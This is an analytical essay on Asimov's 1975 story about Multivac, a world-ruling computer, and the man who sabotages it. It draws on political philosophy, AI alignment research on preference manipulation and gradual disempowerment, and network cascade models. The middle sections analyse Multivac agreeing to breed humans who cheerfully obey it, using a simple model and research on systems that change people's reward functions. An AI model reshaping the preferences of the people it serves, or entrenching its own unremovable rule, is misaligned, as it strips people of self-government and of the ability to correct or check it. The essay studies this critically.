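# Asimov's "The Life and Times of Multivac": the sabotage of a benevolent machine ruler

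## What happens in the story, and how did it come to be written?

Isaac Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975) is a science-fiction short story about Multivac, a computer that governs the whole Earth for the good of its people, and the man who destroys it. Multivac keeps five million people safe and comfortable. Ronald Bakst, who designs mathematical games, spends years earning its trust and loses all his friends in the process. He then uses that trust to shut the machine down permanently. The story is about six magazine pages long and ends moments after the shutdown.

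### Commission, title and reprints

The New York Times Magazine, the newspaper's Sunday supplement, printed the story on 5 January 1975. Asimov (1920–1992) was by then one of the best-known science writers in the United States. He had taught biochemistry at Boston University's medical school, gave up full-time teaching in 1958 to write, and had some 470 books to his credit when he died, according to the Howard Gotlieb Archival Research Center's *The Inventory of the Isaac Asimov Collection*. The inventory also lists an article about the World's Fair of 2014 that he published in the same magazine in August 1964.

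Reference works often describe the story as the first piece of fiction that The New York Times ever commissioned and published. The usual source is Asimov's autobiography, *In Joy Still Felt* (1980). The copyright line on the 1975 reprint in the magazine Creative Computing names The New York Times Company rather than Asimov, as one might expect if the newspaper had ordered the work. This supports the claim that the story was commissioned, but the claim that it was the first, though plausible, still rests on Asimov's word.

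Asimov originally called the story "Mathematical Games", after Bakst's occupation, but it was published as "The Life and Times of Multivac". Once he had seen the new title in print, he decided he liked it. The Multivac in this story has its own history and powers, though the title could suggest that it is the same machine as the Multivacs in a number of Asimov's other stories, which form only a loose series.

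Creative Computing, a magazine for teachers and hobbyists, published the first reprint within the year. The full text appeared in its November–December 1975 issue, whose theme was the social impact of computers. The neighbouring pages give a fair idea of what people then meant by a computer threat. The editorial by David Ahl, the magazine's founder and editor, began with supermarket bar codes, then covered fraud, billing errors that no human would correct, election forecasts and program bugs. He concluded that the computer was a convenient scapegoat for faults in the data, the design or the running of the program. Ahl's *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1* (1976) also included the story.

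Asimov included the story in a book of his own that same year. The library record in CAVAL's *The Bicentennial man and other stories* lists it sixth among the twelve pieces in the collection's first edition, published by Doubleday. In 1994 David Hartwell and Kathryn Cramer chose it for *The Ascent of Wonder*, an anthology of nearly a thousand pages of hard science fiction, the branch of the genre in which writers try to keep the science sound. SFADB's *The Ascent of Wonder* lists it with stories by Ursula K. Le Guin, Arthur C. Clarke and Nathaniel Hawthorne.

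### The preface

In a short preface to the story's reprint in Creative Computing, Asimov explains why he built the story as he did. He calls science fiction "the literature of change" because, by definition, its stories are set in societies that changes in science and technology have made very different from the present one. He credits its writers with thinking about television, nuclear bombs and interplanetary exploration long before most scientists and government leaders did.

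Asimov then observes that the question of man versus machine is on many people's minds, but that anyone who argues it from the standpoint of the present will bury it under "emotional hangups and side issues". He therefore moves the question several centuries ahead and assumes that today's world has ended in catastrophe and that the remaining technology saved what was left of mankind. In this new world, human beings are few, the machine is powerful beyond anything now imaginable, and the problem has become "stark and simple".

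Philosophers do something similar in thought experiments, where they remove everything from a case except the feature they want to examine. The story's world has no rival states or companies, and nobody owns Multivac or gives it orders, so most of the troubles on Ahl's list could not arise there.

### The world of Multivac

Asimov covers the history in a few lines. Unspecified "great catastrophes" killed most of humanity. Computers saved the survivors and directed the recovery, improving their own designs until they had all merged into a single machine, Multivac.

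Five million people are left, about one for every eight hundred alive when the story came out. They live scattered, with an average of about thirty square kilometres of land each. They seldom meet anyone outside a small circle except by arrangement, and much of their contact is through projected images. Most of the old cities are gone and their sites have been cleared. Multivac also runs fifty million robots, which tend the parklands so unobtrusively that people rarely see one at work.

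People also live a long time. Bakst is in his nineties and only beginning to show his age. Everyone may choose a way of life unless Multivac judges it harmful to human happiness, and Bakst has spent the last twenty-three years on his games.

Multivac is spread around the globe, connected by wire, optical fibre and microwave links, and its brain consists of a hundred subsidiary units that act as one. Anyone can speak to it and get an answer at one of its nearly a million outlets, about one for every five people. It can talk to everybody at once without neglecting larger problems. Its voice is beautiful, neither quite male nor quite female, and it speaks whatever language the listener understands best. Close to any of its centres, a visitor also hears the soft, continuous whisper of the machine at work, and the story's ending depends on that sound.

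### The plot

The story opens in the middle of a trial. Simon Hines has tried to smash one of Multivac's outlets in front of Bakst, a hopeless gesture against a machine that spans the world. Multivac is the judge, there is no prosecution or defence, and anyone on Earth may watch. Bakst has to watch because he is a witness. Noreen, a woman past eighty who has lived with him for five years, refuses to watch and walks out before he testifies. When Multivac calls on him, Bakst gives evidence against Hines, who loses the right to work for two years.

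Bakst then spends fifteen days alone, without visits or calls. He works on his games and waits, fairly sure that the isolation cannot become permanent until the Congress has tried him. Despite its name, the Congress is just fourteen men and women who have appointed themselves to discuss ending Multivac's rule. Bakst used to be a member.

On the fifteenth day Noreen comes trudging over the hill. He thanks her for being back, but she says that she isn't back and that the Congress has sent her. She hesitates, then accepts lunch, and they quarrel. She accuses him of betraying his friends. He answers that Multivac knew the facts anyway, and that silence would have made him an accessory without helping Hines. He reminds her how people lived in the twentieth century, and she dismisses this as "demon tales". She thinks human beings could now run the robots themselves, and will go soft and die if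 they don't.

She is just as scornful about his games. Bakst wants to tell her that they matter, but cannot see how to do it safely. He mentions a problem based on patterns of genes before she cuts him off. She says that the Congress will try him, and that afterwards no one will see him or speak to him. Multivac will protect him from violence, but it will not force anybody to keep him company. At the door, she adds that he will still have Multivac to talk to. As he watches her go, Bakst thinks that he will indeed have to talk to Multivac.

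Asimov now reveals that more than ten years earlier, Bakst had come to see Multivac's worldwide network as a mathematical game with rules he could analyse. Once he had learned the game, he left the Congress, because its members could only talk, and Multivac lets people talk as much as they like. Everything he has done since, including providing the evidence against Hines, has been meant to win Multivac's good will. Asimov does not yet reveal what Bakst wants it for, only that Hines has brought on a crisis before Bakst was ready and that Bakst must now hurry.

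So Bakst applies for an interview. This is much harder to get than an answer at an outlet, because it takes time and privacy and Multivac has to judge it necessary. As Multivac has improved itself, it has grown more aware of its own worth and less patient with trivial requests. Bakst has little confidence that it will agree, but he flies to the nearest substation and goes in person because he feels this will bring him closer to the machine than a projected image would.

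Multivac greets Bakst in a quiet voice that seems to come from just beside his ear, and remarks that his fellow human beings disapprove of him. Bakst replies that this does not matter, since he accepts Multivac's decisions as being for the good of the species. Multivac wonders why so many people fail to understand that, a question it has not yet finished analysing.

Bakst then asks for help with his gene problem. Multivac objects that there are too many possible combinations even to list, and when Bakst suggests a way to narrow them down, it asks how it could justify the time. At one point it makes an odd clicking noise, and Bakst shivers at the thought that it might be holding back a laugh. He decides to tell it directly that the right combination of genes might produce human beings more eager to be happy and more content to leave decisions to Multivac. Multivac calls the idea good and agrees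 to devote some time to it.

Two months pass, and small things begin to go wrong with the world's technology, never seriously or for long. Bakst notes each failure with sombre pleasure. When he returns a call from Noreen, the connection breaks three times before it holds. He tells her he is in Denver, which is now open ground in Colorado that still has the city's name. It is late on a summer day, and ten robots are working within sight. One of the places where Multivac's lines converge is behind him, built almost like a small fortress.

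Noreen tells Bakst that his trial will take place immediately. Images of the Congress appear around her, six men and eight women who were all once his friends. Their leader, so far as human beings still have leaders, is Eldred, a woman of a hundred and twenty. Bakst is charged with betraying mankind by asking Multivac to help breed a race of willing slaves. Eldred does not want to hear his defence because she believes she already knows it: nobody can resist Multivac, and people are secure under it. Bakst says that this is not his defence, and after the images exchange silent glances, she lets him speak.

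Bakst admits the request and explains its purpose. Multivac was bound to want such a contented humanity, and the problem has no end, so the machine has been using all its spare capacity on it and running the world on the minimum. This has caused the small breakdowns they have all noticed. Noreen points out that the distraction will pass, and that if Multivac solves the problem, their slavery will be permanent. Bakst replies that for now it is too busy even to notice this conversation. From his other mathematical game, he has learned that a network like Multivac's must have at least one point where a break will bring down all the rest. That point is in Denver, and Multivac knows of it and guards it heavily, but it trusts Bakst.

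He is already walking towards it at an easy pace as he talks, and the fourteen images move with him. None of the robots intervenes. He reaches the grid, wishing he had had more time to make certain, and uncouples a joint with a sharp pull.

The whispering stops, and Bakst holds his breath, because if it starts again he has chosen the wrong place. It doesn't, and when he turns round, the distant robots are still working and none is coming for him. He tells the Congress that Multivac has burned out and no one can rebuild it. He has been working towards this since the day he left them, and Hines's attack forced him to act early, because he feared that more such attempts would make the machine double its guard. He is gasping, and feels almost drunk at the sound of his own words. Then he steadies himself and solemnly says that he has given them their freedom.

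The fourteen stare at him without answering, and he becomes aware of how heavy the silence has grown. "You have talked of freedom," he says sharply. "You have it!" Still nobody speaks. The story ends with him asking, much less certainly, "Isn't that what you want?"

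## What do people lose under Multivac's rule?

### Law and punishment

Multivac makes the law, judges offenders and keeps the records. Bakst reflects that other human beings would have convicted Hines more quickly and less fairly, and punished him more crudely. Yet Bakst still thinks of the court as a "tyranny of absolute justice". He seems bothered that the trial leaves human beings nothing to decide, and that even as a witness he can only say what Multivac already knows.

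The story never sets out a legal code, but characters mention two ordinary offences, illegal parenthood and taking up a life-work without permission. People therefore need Multivac's permission to have children and to choose an occupation. The test for an occupation is whether it harms human happiness. The story gives no rule for parenthood, and the only family it mentions is Noreen's, with two children and two grandchildren.

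Multivac's sentences can be mild. Noreen believes that it would have suspended Hines's sentence if no human witness had come forward. Bakst answers that it would not suspend a sentence for an act against itself. If he is right, an attack on Multivac ranks above other crimes, much as treason did under kings. Hines loses his work permits, but nothing suggests that he also loses his home, food or safety. Where machines supply everything else, though, an occupation may be most of what a person has to lose.

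Speech is free, even for the Congress, because, as Asimov puts it, talk is unimportant. Multivac prevents, diverts or punishes only acts. Elsewhere, free speech matters partly because it can lead people to vote, strike or change the government, but under Multivac it doesn't lead to such action.

### The quarrel between Bakst and Noreen

Over lunch, Bakst argues that people now live long, secure and happy lives, that the twentieth century was far worse, and that everyone has work of their own choosing. He is secretly planning to destroy Multivac, so he doesn't believe this argument, or at least doesn't act on it, but that doesn't make it a bad argument.

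Noreen disputes almost none of these facts. She agrees that Multivac's help brought humanity through, and she has no wish to return to the past. But she says "we live worthlessly now". When Bakst mentions their freedom to choose their work, she says they may choose anything "as long as it's unimportant", and that even this can be "taken away at will", as it was from Hines.

Her warning that more help will soften people to death is a prediction, and the question of whether they could manage without Multivac belongs with the story's ending. Her other complaints, which are easy to confuse, would stand even if the comfort lasted forever. She objects that Multivac can take away a person's work, which is a complaint about freedom, and that the work is unimportant, which is a complaint about purpose.

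A person can have either freedom or purpose without the other. An enslaved doctor in ancient Rome had patients whose lives depended on him, but he was not free. The heir to a fortune in a free country may have every liberty but nothing that anyone needs him to do. Removing Multivac would resolve Noreen's complaint about freedom, but not necessarily her complaint about purpose, since the robots would still be there to do the work.

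### Is it slavery?

Bakst calls life under Multivac security, but Eldred tells him the rest of them call it slavery. Nobody whips these people or makes them work, so the word "slavery" needs some defence. The best defence available comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who has revived a republican idea of freedom that goes back to Rome.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something stops you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin therefore held that a choice is free only if nobody interferes with any of the options, including those you don't want. He compared the options to doors, all of which must be open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could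 shut any of them at will. On his account you are still unfree, because you can go where you like only with the doorkeeper's permission. Pettit calls freedom from such power non-domination, and even a kind master denies it to you.

By Hobbes's standard, Bakst is free to design his games, because Multivac has never objected to them. Berlin would point to the occupations that Multivac forbids. Pettit would say that even the games are not a free choice, since Bakst can continue only as long as Multivac judges them harmless. Pettit also counts the freedom to change one's occupation among the basic liberties that every free person should have. Hines's punishment would not by itself show Pettit that people are unfree, because he accepts that free people may go to prison for their crimes. In his view, their freedom depends on whether they control the law they are subject to.

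Bakst's own conduct supports the charge better than Hines's sentence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who studies his master's moods, learns to stay on his good side and so suffers less and less interference. His life improves, but it would be strange to say he is becoming free. Bakst has spent years doing much the same. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", free people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Bakst cannot explain his games even to Noreen, in his own home, because he doesn't know how to do it safely.

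A defender of Multivac could reply that republicans object only to arbitrary power, meaning power under no one's control. On the procedural view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, power is not arbitrary if effective and publicly known rules or goals reliably constrain it. Multivac does fairly well by this standard, since everyone can know its goal and watch its trials. But Multivac redesigns itself, so its goal constrains it only as long as it chooses to keep that goal.

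Another view, the democratic one, is that the people subject to a power must control it themselves. Pettit's example is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her, but only on her own instructions. Multivac fails this test because none of the five million people it rules can take back the power it holds over them.

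The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's theory to superintelligent AI and argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. It might consult them and always act for their good, but he holds that the final check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could defeat every attempt. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) sets out this argument step by step and then answers it. Hines's attack fits Sparrow's argument well. Bakst's success does not refute it, because a secret that one man has worked out is not a check on government. The other five million people could not have used the secret, and it put no pressure on Multivac to govern better.

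The simplest reply to Sparrow is that welfare is enough. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet" and be taken care of all the time. Luck himself replies more carefully, accepting that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but asking whether that must be bad. An all-powerful and perfectly good God would also dominate them, and many who value freedom still hope that such a God exists. Parents dominate their children too, and few people would want to abolish parenthood.

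Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that is about to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy to protect its luxuries. A machine that could step in and stop this would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. He concludes that people should want the best amount of freedom, which may not be the greatest amount.

This works as a reply to Sparrow, but it does little to defend Multivac's rule. Luck would accept a ruler that gives people as much freedom as possible and interferes only when that is right. Multivac instead aims to make people happy, and it requires a permit for a person's life-work. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet his condition.

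Eldred's comparison to slavery is accurate about power but misleading about labour, because Multivac works for its subjects and takes only their right to decide. They are more like wards, or the pets in Wozniak's comparison, than slaves.

### Work that matters

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme version of something like Noreen's complaint about purpose. Bostrom imagines a world in which technology can do every useful thing better than people can, and asks what would be left for them. Losing paid work is the milder problem, because people could still bring up children, keep fit or study. The deeper problem is that machines might achieve the results of these activities better too, leaving no practical need for human effort.

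Bostrom thinks several things could still give such lives value, including pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, and artificial purposes. People adopt an artificial purpose because pursuing it makes a worthwhile activity possible, as players of a game do. Bakst's games, as Noreen understands them, are a good example. If Bostrom is right, she is too quick to dismiss them as drawing lines on paper, and the lives of people in perfect comfort need not be worthless.

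Noreen wants more than absorbing activity. She wants important things to depend on what people do, and she names farms, mines and factories. A game cannot provide that while it remains a game. Her world still has important matters to settle, such as who may have children, what counts as a crime and what kind of people there should be in future. Deciding these would be serious work for human beings even if Multivac decided them better. Multivac keeps these decisions for itself, so part of the lost purpose is lost self-government. The rest is the loss of necessary labour, which any society with enough good robots would face.

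### Why Multivac agrees to the breeding plan

The plan to breed people who gladly obey Multivac would make the loss of self-government permanent. Bakst proposes it as a trick, which works only because Multivac has good reason, by its own standards, to agree.

The builders of Multivac's earliest versions designed it to decide for the good of the species, and Multivac says it has kept to this purpose while redesigning itself. It seems to measure that good by happiness, which is also its test for whether to permit an occupation. With hunger and danger gone, discontent with its rule is one of the few large sources of unhappiness left.

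In the full text that Ahl reprinted, Bakst tells the Congress that he asked for a gene combination that would make people cheerfully accept Multivac's direction and leave them no worse off in any respect. He explains that Multivac's ethics let nothing prevent human happiness, and that nothing could increase happiness more than accepting Multivac. By that measure, the plan's only drawback is the time needed for an enormous search.

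This is Bakst's account of Multivac's motives. Multivac itself says only, after a hesitation, that the idea is good. Vanity is another possible motive, given Multivac's growing sense of its own worth. But Multivac agrees to spend the time only after Bakst gives it a reason that concerns human happiness. It then neglects the running of the world for two months, which would be foolish if it wanted only to protect its own power but might make sense if it sincerely wanted people to be happy.

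### When a ruler would rather change the people

A small calculation shows how good intentions can lead to this. Suppose a ruler adds up the contentment that each generation reports, in points, and wants the largest total. It can work on better conditions, which raise every generation's score by *g* points. Or it can work on altering people. In that case the first generation's score falls by *c* points, because the ruler is neglecting everything else, and every later generation's score rises by *a* points. Over *H* generations, better conditions add *gH* points in all, while altering people adds *a*(*H* − 1) − *c*. If *a* is greater than *g*, altering people wins whenever

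*H* > (*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *g*).

If *a* is no greater than *g*, it never wins. The table sets *a* and *c* at 20 points each and varies only how much good better conditions can still do.

| State of the world | Gain per generation from better conditions (*g*) | Total over 5 generations: better conditions | Total over 5 generations: altering people | The ruler alters people if it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
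| Just after the catastrophes | 25 | 125 | 60 | never |
| Recovery | 10 | 50 | 60 | 5 generations or more |
| Comfort | 2 | 10 | 60 | 3 generations or more |

The ruler has the same goal in every row. Hungry and frightened people gain most from food and safety, so it feeds and protects them, and they have good reason to call it benevolent. Once they are comfortable, more comfort adds little, and the ruler can advance its goal further by changing the people. Multivac's world is in the bottom row, so its record of rescuing humanity is weak evidence about what it will do next.

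The answer also depends on whose scores the ruler counts, even if nothing else changes. Suppose people alive today would rate their contented, obedient descendants' lives 30 points below their own. By their scoring, altering people lowers the total by 20 points at first and by 30 more in every later generation, so leaving people unaltered always scores higher.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. Standard methods for training AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. In their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the system's actions can change both the world and the person's reward function, which is how the person scores what happens.

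In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions, where the altered one cannot be changed back. If the altered person's long-run average score is higher, by some margin, than the best the unaltered person could give, a system that looks far enough ahead will always influence the person. Similarly, in the example of the ruler, the loss *c* delays the decision, but only the comparison between *a* and *g* determines whether a sufficiently far-sighted ruler will alter people. Making a system look less far ahead does not reliably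 prevent influence, since some influence, such as clickbait, brings reward immediately.

The paper compares eight ways to choose the judge. A system could go by Bob's original preferences, which would protect him here. But if Bob had started as a believer, the same rule would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related worry, that a system closely tied to people's past preferences will fit them less and less as culture and circumstances change.

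A more cautious rule lets the system act only in ways that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. This would block the breeding plan, because people like Noreen would reject it. But it would also block many other actions, and in some cases it would allow none. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight rules either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use.

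In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how AI systems influence what people want. They argue that some influence is inevitable, so satisfied preferences cannot show whether a system has respected people or moulded them. They divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, and propose that a system should not set these layers against one another. People should also still endorse what happened when they judge it by the preferences they have at the end.

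Bakst's plan would pass both tests. People bred for cheerful obedience would feel little inner conflict and would fully endorse the result. Nobody would remember being converted, because they would never have held any other view. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and a requirement that influence should empower people. In a case like Multivac's, nearly all the protection would have to come from those conditions.

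Multivac's willingness to change people's interests is also the most serious problem for the view that welfare is enough. A ruler that reliably serves people's interests is safe only if those interests stay independent of the ruler. Multivac would in effect be breeding Berlin's contented prisoner, and no one could tell from the prisoner's happiness that anything was wrong.

### Losing influence without a ruler

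People could also lose control without a Multivac. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output pays for labour. If machines do the work more cheaply, people lose much of that leverage. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and firms and governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't.

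In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say in the economy. The researchers would count this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends, and Noreen would agree. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which is not guaranteed.

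Multivac's subjects have already lost the leverage that comes from being needed, and their comfort depends entirely on Multivac's goal. In the gradual scenario, where people lose their influence to thousands of competing firms, agencies and machines, they might not have even that protection. They would also have no single thing to switch off, whereas the Congress knows exactly what rules it and Bakst can disable Multivac by pulling a joint.

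## Could Bakst's sabotage work?

Simon Hines attacked one outlet out of nearly a million. Bakst thinks he was an idiot, because a computer with millions of robots can defend itself and because smashing the outlet would have achieved nothing. People nearby would have used another one. An outlet is at the edge of the network and relays no traffic, so the hundred units of Multivac's brain would have carried on without it.

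Bakst plans to earn Multivac's trust, give it an endless problem to absorb its spare circuits, and break a single connection at a junction, hoping that overloading will bring down everything else. He needs both the trust and the distraction. In the last scene, he tells the Congress that Multivac might still rouse itself if any of them came close. Without the distraction, it would stop even him.

### Earning trust

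The easiest part of the plan to believe is that Bakst could hide his intentions from Multivac. Multivac can watch what people do, but nothing in the story suggests that it can read their thoughts, and Bakst tells nobody what he is planning. Multivac learned no new facts about the crime from his evidence against Hines, and could only have learned something about Bakst himself.

Both a loyal subject and a patient saboteur would have testified, so the testimony alone proves little. But Bakst lost the last of his friends by testifying, which is a lot to give up for a pretence. Multivac has noticed this loss, since it mentions his unpopularity right after greeting him.

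### The gene problem

Multivac tells Bakst that a human cell has six billion different genes, each with an average of perhaps fifty existing variants. Choosing one variant of each gene gives

50^(6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10^(10.2 billion)

combinations, a number with about 10.2 billion digits. Multivac objects that even if it listed them at top speed for the longest possible lifetime of the universe, it would cover only an infinitesimal fraction. On these figures it is right.

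The figure for genes is wrong, though. GENCODE, a project that catalogues human genes, lists 19,442 that carry instructions for making proteins, and fewer than 80,000 of all kinds. Six billion is roughly the number of base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA, in a human cell. *The Gene Guessing Game* takes one copy of the genome to be three billion base pairs long, and most cells hold two copies. Asimov may have confused genes with base pairs.

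Nobody knew the true number of genes in 1975, but the published guesses were far lower than Multivac's. According to *Alternative Transcripts Diversify Genome Function for Phenome Relevance to Health and Diseases*, a researcher named Vogel calculated in 1964 that there were 6.7 million, about a thousandth of Multivac's figure. He found this number "disturbingly high" and preferred another method, which gave 67,000.

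The mistake doesn't affect the plot, because 20,000 genes still give about 10^34,000 combinations. Even with only 22 genes, listing every combination at a billion billion a second would take more than fifty times the present age of the universe.

Bakst replies that nobody needs a complete list. He says some combinations are more probable than others, and "building probability upon probability" can cut the task enormously. Asimov does not describe the method, but a simple case shows how such a shortcut could work. Suppose each gene affected contentment independently of the others. Multivac could then score every variant separately and choose the best variant of each gene, which for 20,000 genes means a million scores. If genes acted in pairs, it would have to score about 500 billion pairs of variants, and if they acted in threes, about 170 million billion sets of three. It would then still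 have to find the best overall combination from those scores.

A search like this is a better trap than a plainly impossible task, which Multivac would have turned down. Multivac can complete each stage, and doing so may improve the answer, but there is always another layer of interactions to examine. Bakst seems to be counting on something similar when he tells the Congress, in the full text that Ahl reprinted, that the desirability of the result will lure Multivac on to greater and greater complications.

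Noreen objects that the distraction must eventually end, whether or not Multivac finds a solution. Bakst needs it to last only until he reaches the grid, but he has taken a serious risk. If Multivac had found a good enough answer during those two months, Bakst would have given it a way to breed willing subjects and gained nothing.

Noreen overlooks another way the distraction could end. Multivac promised only "some time", so it could limit how long it spends on the problem. On Bakst's account of its ethics, Multivac has no reason to stop while it thinks an answer is possible, which is believable for a machine with a single goal. It is harder to see why such a machine could not search a little more slowly and keep watching its own defences, since the whole project depends on them.

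### Does every network have a fatal point?

The last part of the plan depends on a mathematical claim. Bakst says he has demonstrated that any network built like Multivac's, however complicated and redundant, has at least one place into which all the currents can funnel "under particular circumstances". He says that interfering with that place will overload other parts, which will break down and overload still others until nothing is left. Earlier in the story, though, Asimov describes the idea as a puzzle about a point "which, on disconnection…" and breaks off before giving the consequence, which could simply be that the network falls into pieces.

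As a claim about connection, it is false, because some networks have no cut point, which is a point whose removal splits the network into separate parts. *Articulation Points in Complex Networks* (Tian, Bashan and colleagues, 2016) calls this an "articulation point". Three computers joined in a triangle have no cut point, because if any one of them fails, the other two still have a direct link. Cutting one link doesn't separate them either, since messages can go round the other way. A larger network also has no cut point if every pair of points is joined by at least two paths that share no intermediate points.

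Many real networks lack this protection. Tian and colleagues found that about 24% of the points in the power grids of two US regions were cut points, as were almost 20% of those in the road networks of three states. But 22 of the 28 food webs they examined had none, so the extinction of any one species would not have disconnected those webs. They also note that a fast, standard algorithm can find every cut point in a network. Multivac could therefore have found its own cut points and built links around them.

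Engineers had worked on this problem before Asimov wrote the story. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) considered how several hundred stations could keep communicating after an enemy attack. He compared a star, which fails if its centre fails, with a mesh that has no centre. In tests on a mesh of 324 stations, about three times the minimum number of links was enough to keep nearly all the surviving stations connected, even after very heavy attacks had destroyed many stations. However, Baran assumed that every station and link could handle all the traffic it received. His results therefore address the claim about connection but not the one about overload.

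Even removing a cut point would only divide Multivac. Each piece would keep its share of the hundred units and could go on working. To shut down the whole machine, Bakst needs the failure to spread.

### How overload spreads

Suppose *n* identical parallel lines share a load, each carrying *L*. If one fails, each of the others must carry *nL*/(*n* − 1), which is *L*/(*n* − 1) more than before. They survive if each has spare capacity of at least 1/(*n* − 1) of its normal load.

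Take four lines that carry 25 units each and can carry 30. They look safe, with a fifth of their normal load to spare. But when one fails, the other three must carry 33.3 units each, so they all fail too. If each line could carry 35, the three would hold. More lines reduce the spare capacity that each one needs:

| Equal lines | Load on each survivor after one loss (normal load = 100) | Spare capacity needed |
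|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100% |
| 4 | 133 | 33% |
| 5 | 125 | 25% |
| 11 | 110 | 10% |
| 100 | 101 | about 1% |

The last row shows that if Multivac's hundred units shared their work equally, a margin of about 1% would protect them against the loss of any one. Bakst's claim is therefore also false as a universal law of overload. It can still be true of a network with too small a margin, or of one in which some parts carry far more load than others.

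*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) introduced a model of the uneven case. Every pair of points exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a point's load is the number of these paths that run through it. Its capacity is (1 + *α*) times its initial load, so an *α* of 0.2 means each point can carry 20% more than its initial load. Removing one point forces traffic onto new paths. Any point now carrying more than its capacity fails, the traffic shifts again, and this repeats until no more points fail.

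They ran the model on networks of about 5,000 points in which a few points had very many links and most had few. With 20% spare capacity, removing one heavily loaded point disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. In a network of the same size where every point had exactly three links, 5% spare capacity was enough to prevent a cascade. Removing a random point from the uneven networks did little damage on average, since it usually hit one of the many points with small loads.

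Motter and Lai conclude that a large cascade needs a very uneven distribution of load and the loss of one of the most heavily loaded points. Bakst's description of a place where all the currents can funnel together fits both conditions, while Hines's outlet, through which nothing passes, fits neither.

In the model, however, cascades often do less damage than Bakst promises, stopping with a sizeable part of the network still connected. They can also take many steps. In one simulated attack in *Cascading traffic jamming in a two-dimensional Motter and Lai model* (2022), the failures spread through 37 stages.

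### The blackout of 1965

A real cascade had struck the northeastern United States and Ontario less than ten years before the story appeared. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US agency that investigated it for President Johnson, traced it to a relay, a protective switch, at a hydroelectric station on the Ontario side of the Niagara River. Five lines carried power north from the station towards Toronto. Ontario's power company had set each line's relay to disconnect the line at about 375 megawatts, well below its capacity. Demand had since grown, and the operators did not know about the setting.

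On the evening of 9 November, one line was carrying an average of 356 megawatts. At 5:16 an ordinary fluctuation pushed the flow to the limit, and the relay disconnected the line. Its load moved to the other four, which then exceeded their limits and disconnected in about two and a half seconds. By the rule for equal lines, five lines need 25% to spare to survive the loss of one, and the first line had about 5%.

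About 1,500 megawatts that had been flowing to the Toronto area surged south into New York State and broke up the transmission system there. Within four seconds the region had split into four isolated areas, one with too much power and two with too little. New York City's generators had about 1,100 megawatts in reserve, but steam plants cannot raise their output that quickly, and the generators shut down one after another to avoid damage. The blackout covered 80,000 square miles and affected about 30 million people.

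The Federal Power Commission found no evidence of sabotage. The case supports Bakst's basic idea, since one small disconnection brought down a very large system within minutes. But the commission concluded that the cascade "was not inevitable", and that cutting off some customers in time might have prevented the blackout in New York City. Maine kept its power, and so did most of the wider grid, which covered 39 states.

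Motter later studied a similar defence in theory in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*. He found that removing selected further points and links immediately after the first failure drastically reduces the size of a cascade. Multivac could have saved much of itself this way if it had acted fast enough.

### A second use for the gene problem

Asimov presents the gene problem as a way to distract the guard. One can infer that it also helps the failure spread, though nobody in the story says so. The spare circuits that Multivac has put on the problem are presumably the ones that would take over for any part that failed. With all of them busy, the network would be like the four lines with a capacity of 30, and a loss it could normally absorb might bring it down.

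*Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes much the same condition for power grids, where a cascade may begin when a surge exceeds the surplus capacity of one or more lines. This reading would also explain Bakst's vague phrase about particular circumstances, since he would have created them himself.

There are reasons to doubt that the sabotage would work. Using up spare capacity does not always make a large collapse more likely. In *Changes in Cascading Failure Risk with Generator Dispatch Method and System Load Level*, Rezaei and Hines (2013) simulated failures in two model power systems and found that the risk, especially of large blackouts, did not always rise steadily with load. It also depended heavily on which generators supplied the power. Multivac could also easily have freed the circuits by dropping the gene problem as soon as a part failed.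 Multivac was already guarding the point in Denver, which suggests that the point was dangerous even when the machine had spare capacity.

### What the plot leaves unexplained

Even a complete cascade would not explain why Multivac burns out permanently. In the 1965 blackout, relays and safety systems mostly disconnected equipment before the overload could ruin it, and New York City had all its power back by seven the next morning. Multivac apparently has no such protection, or its protection fails, and it has no separate copy from which anyone could restart it.

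Asimov also does not explain how Bakst found the place. Proving that every network has a fatal point would not show where it is, and Bakst himself is uncertain until the whispering stops. Bakst describes electronic and robotic defences that nobody can penetrate, yet they seem to work only while Multivac is paying attention. This is odd, because a locked steel door would have stopped him even when Multivac was busy.

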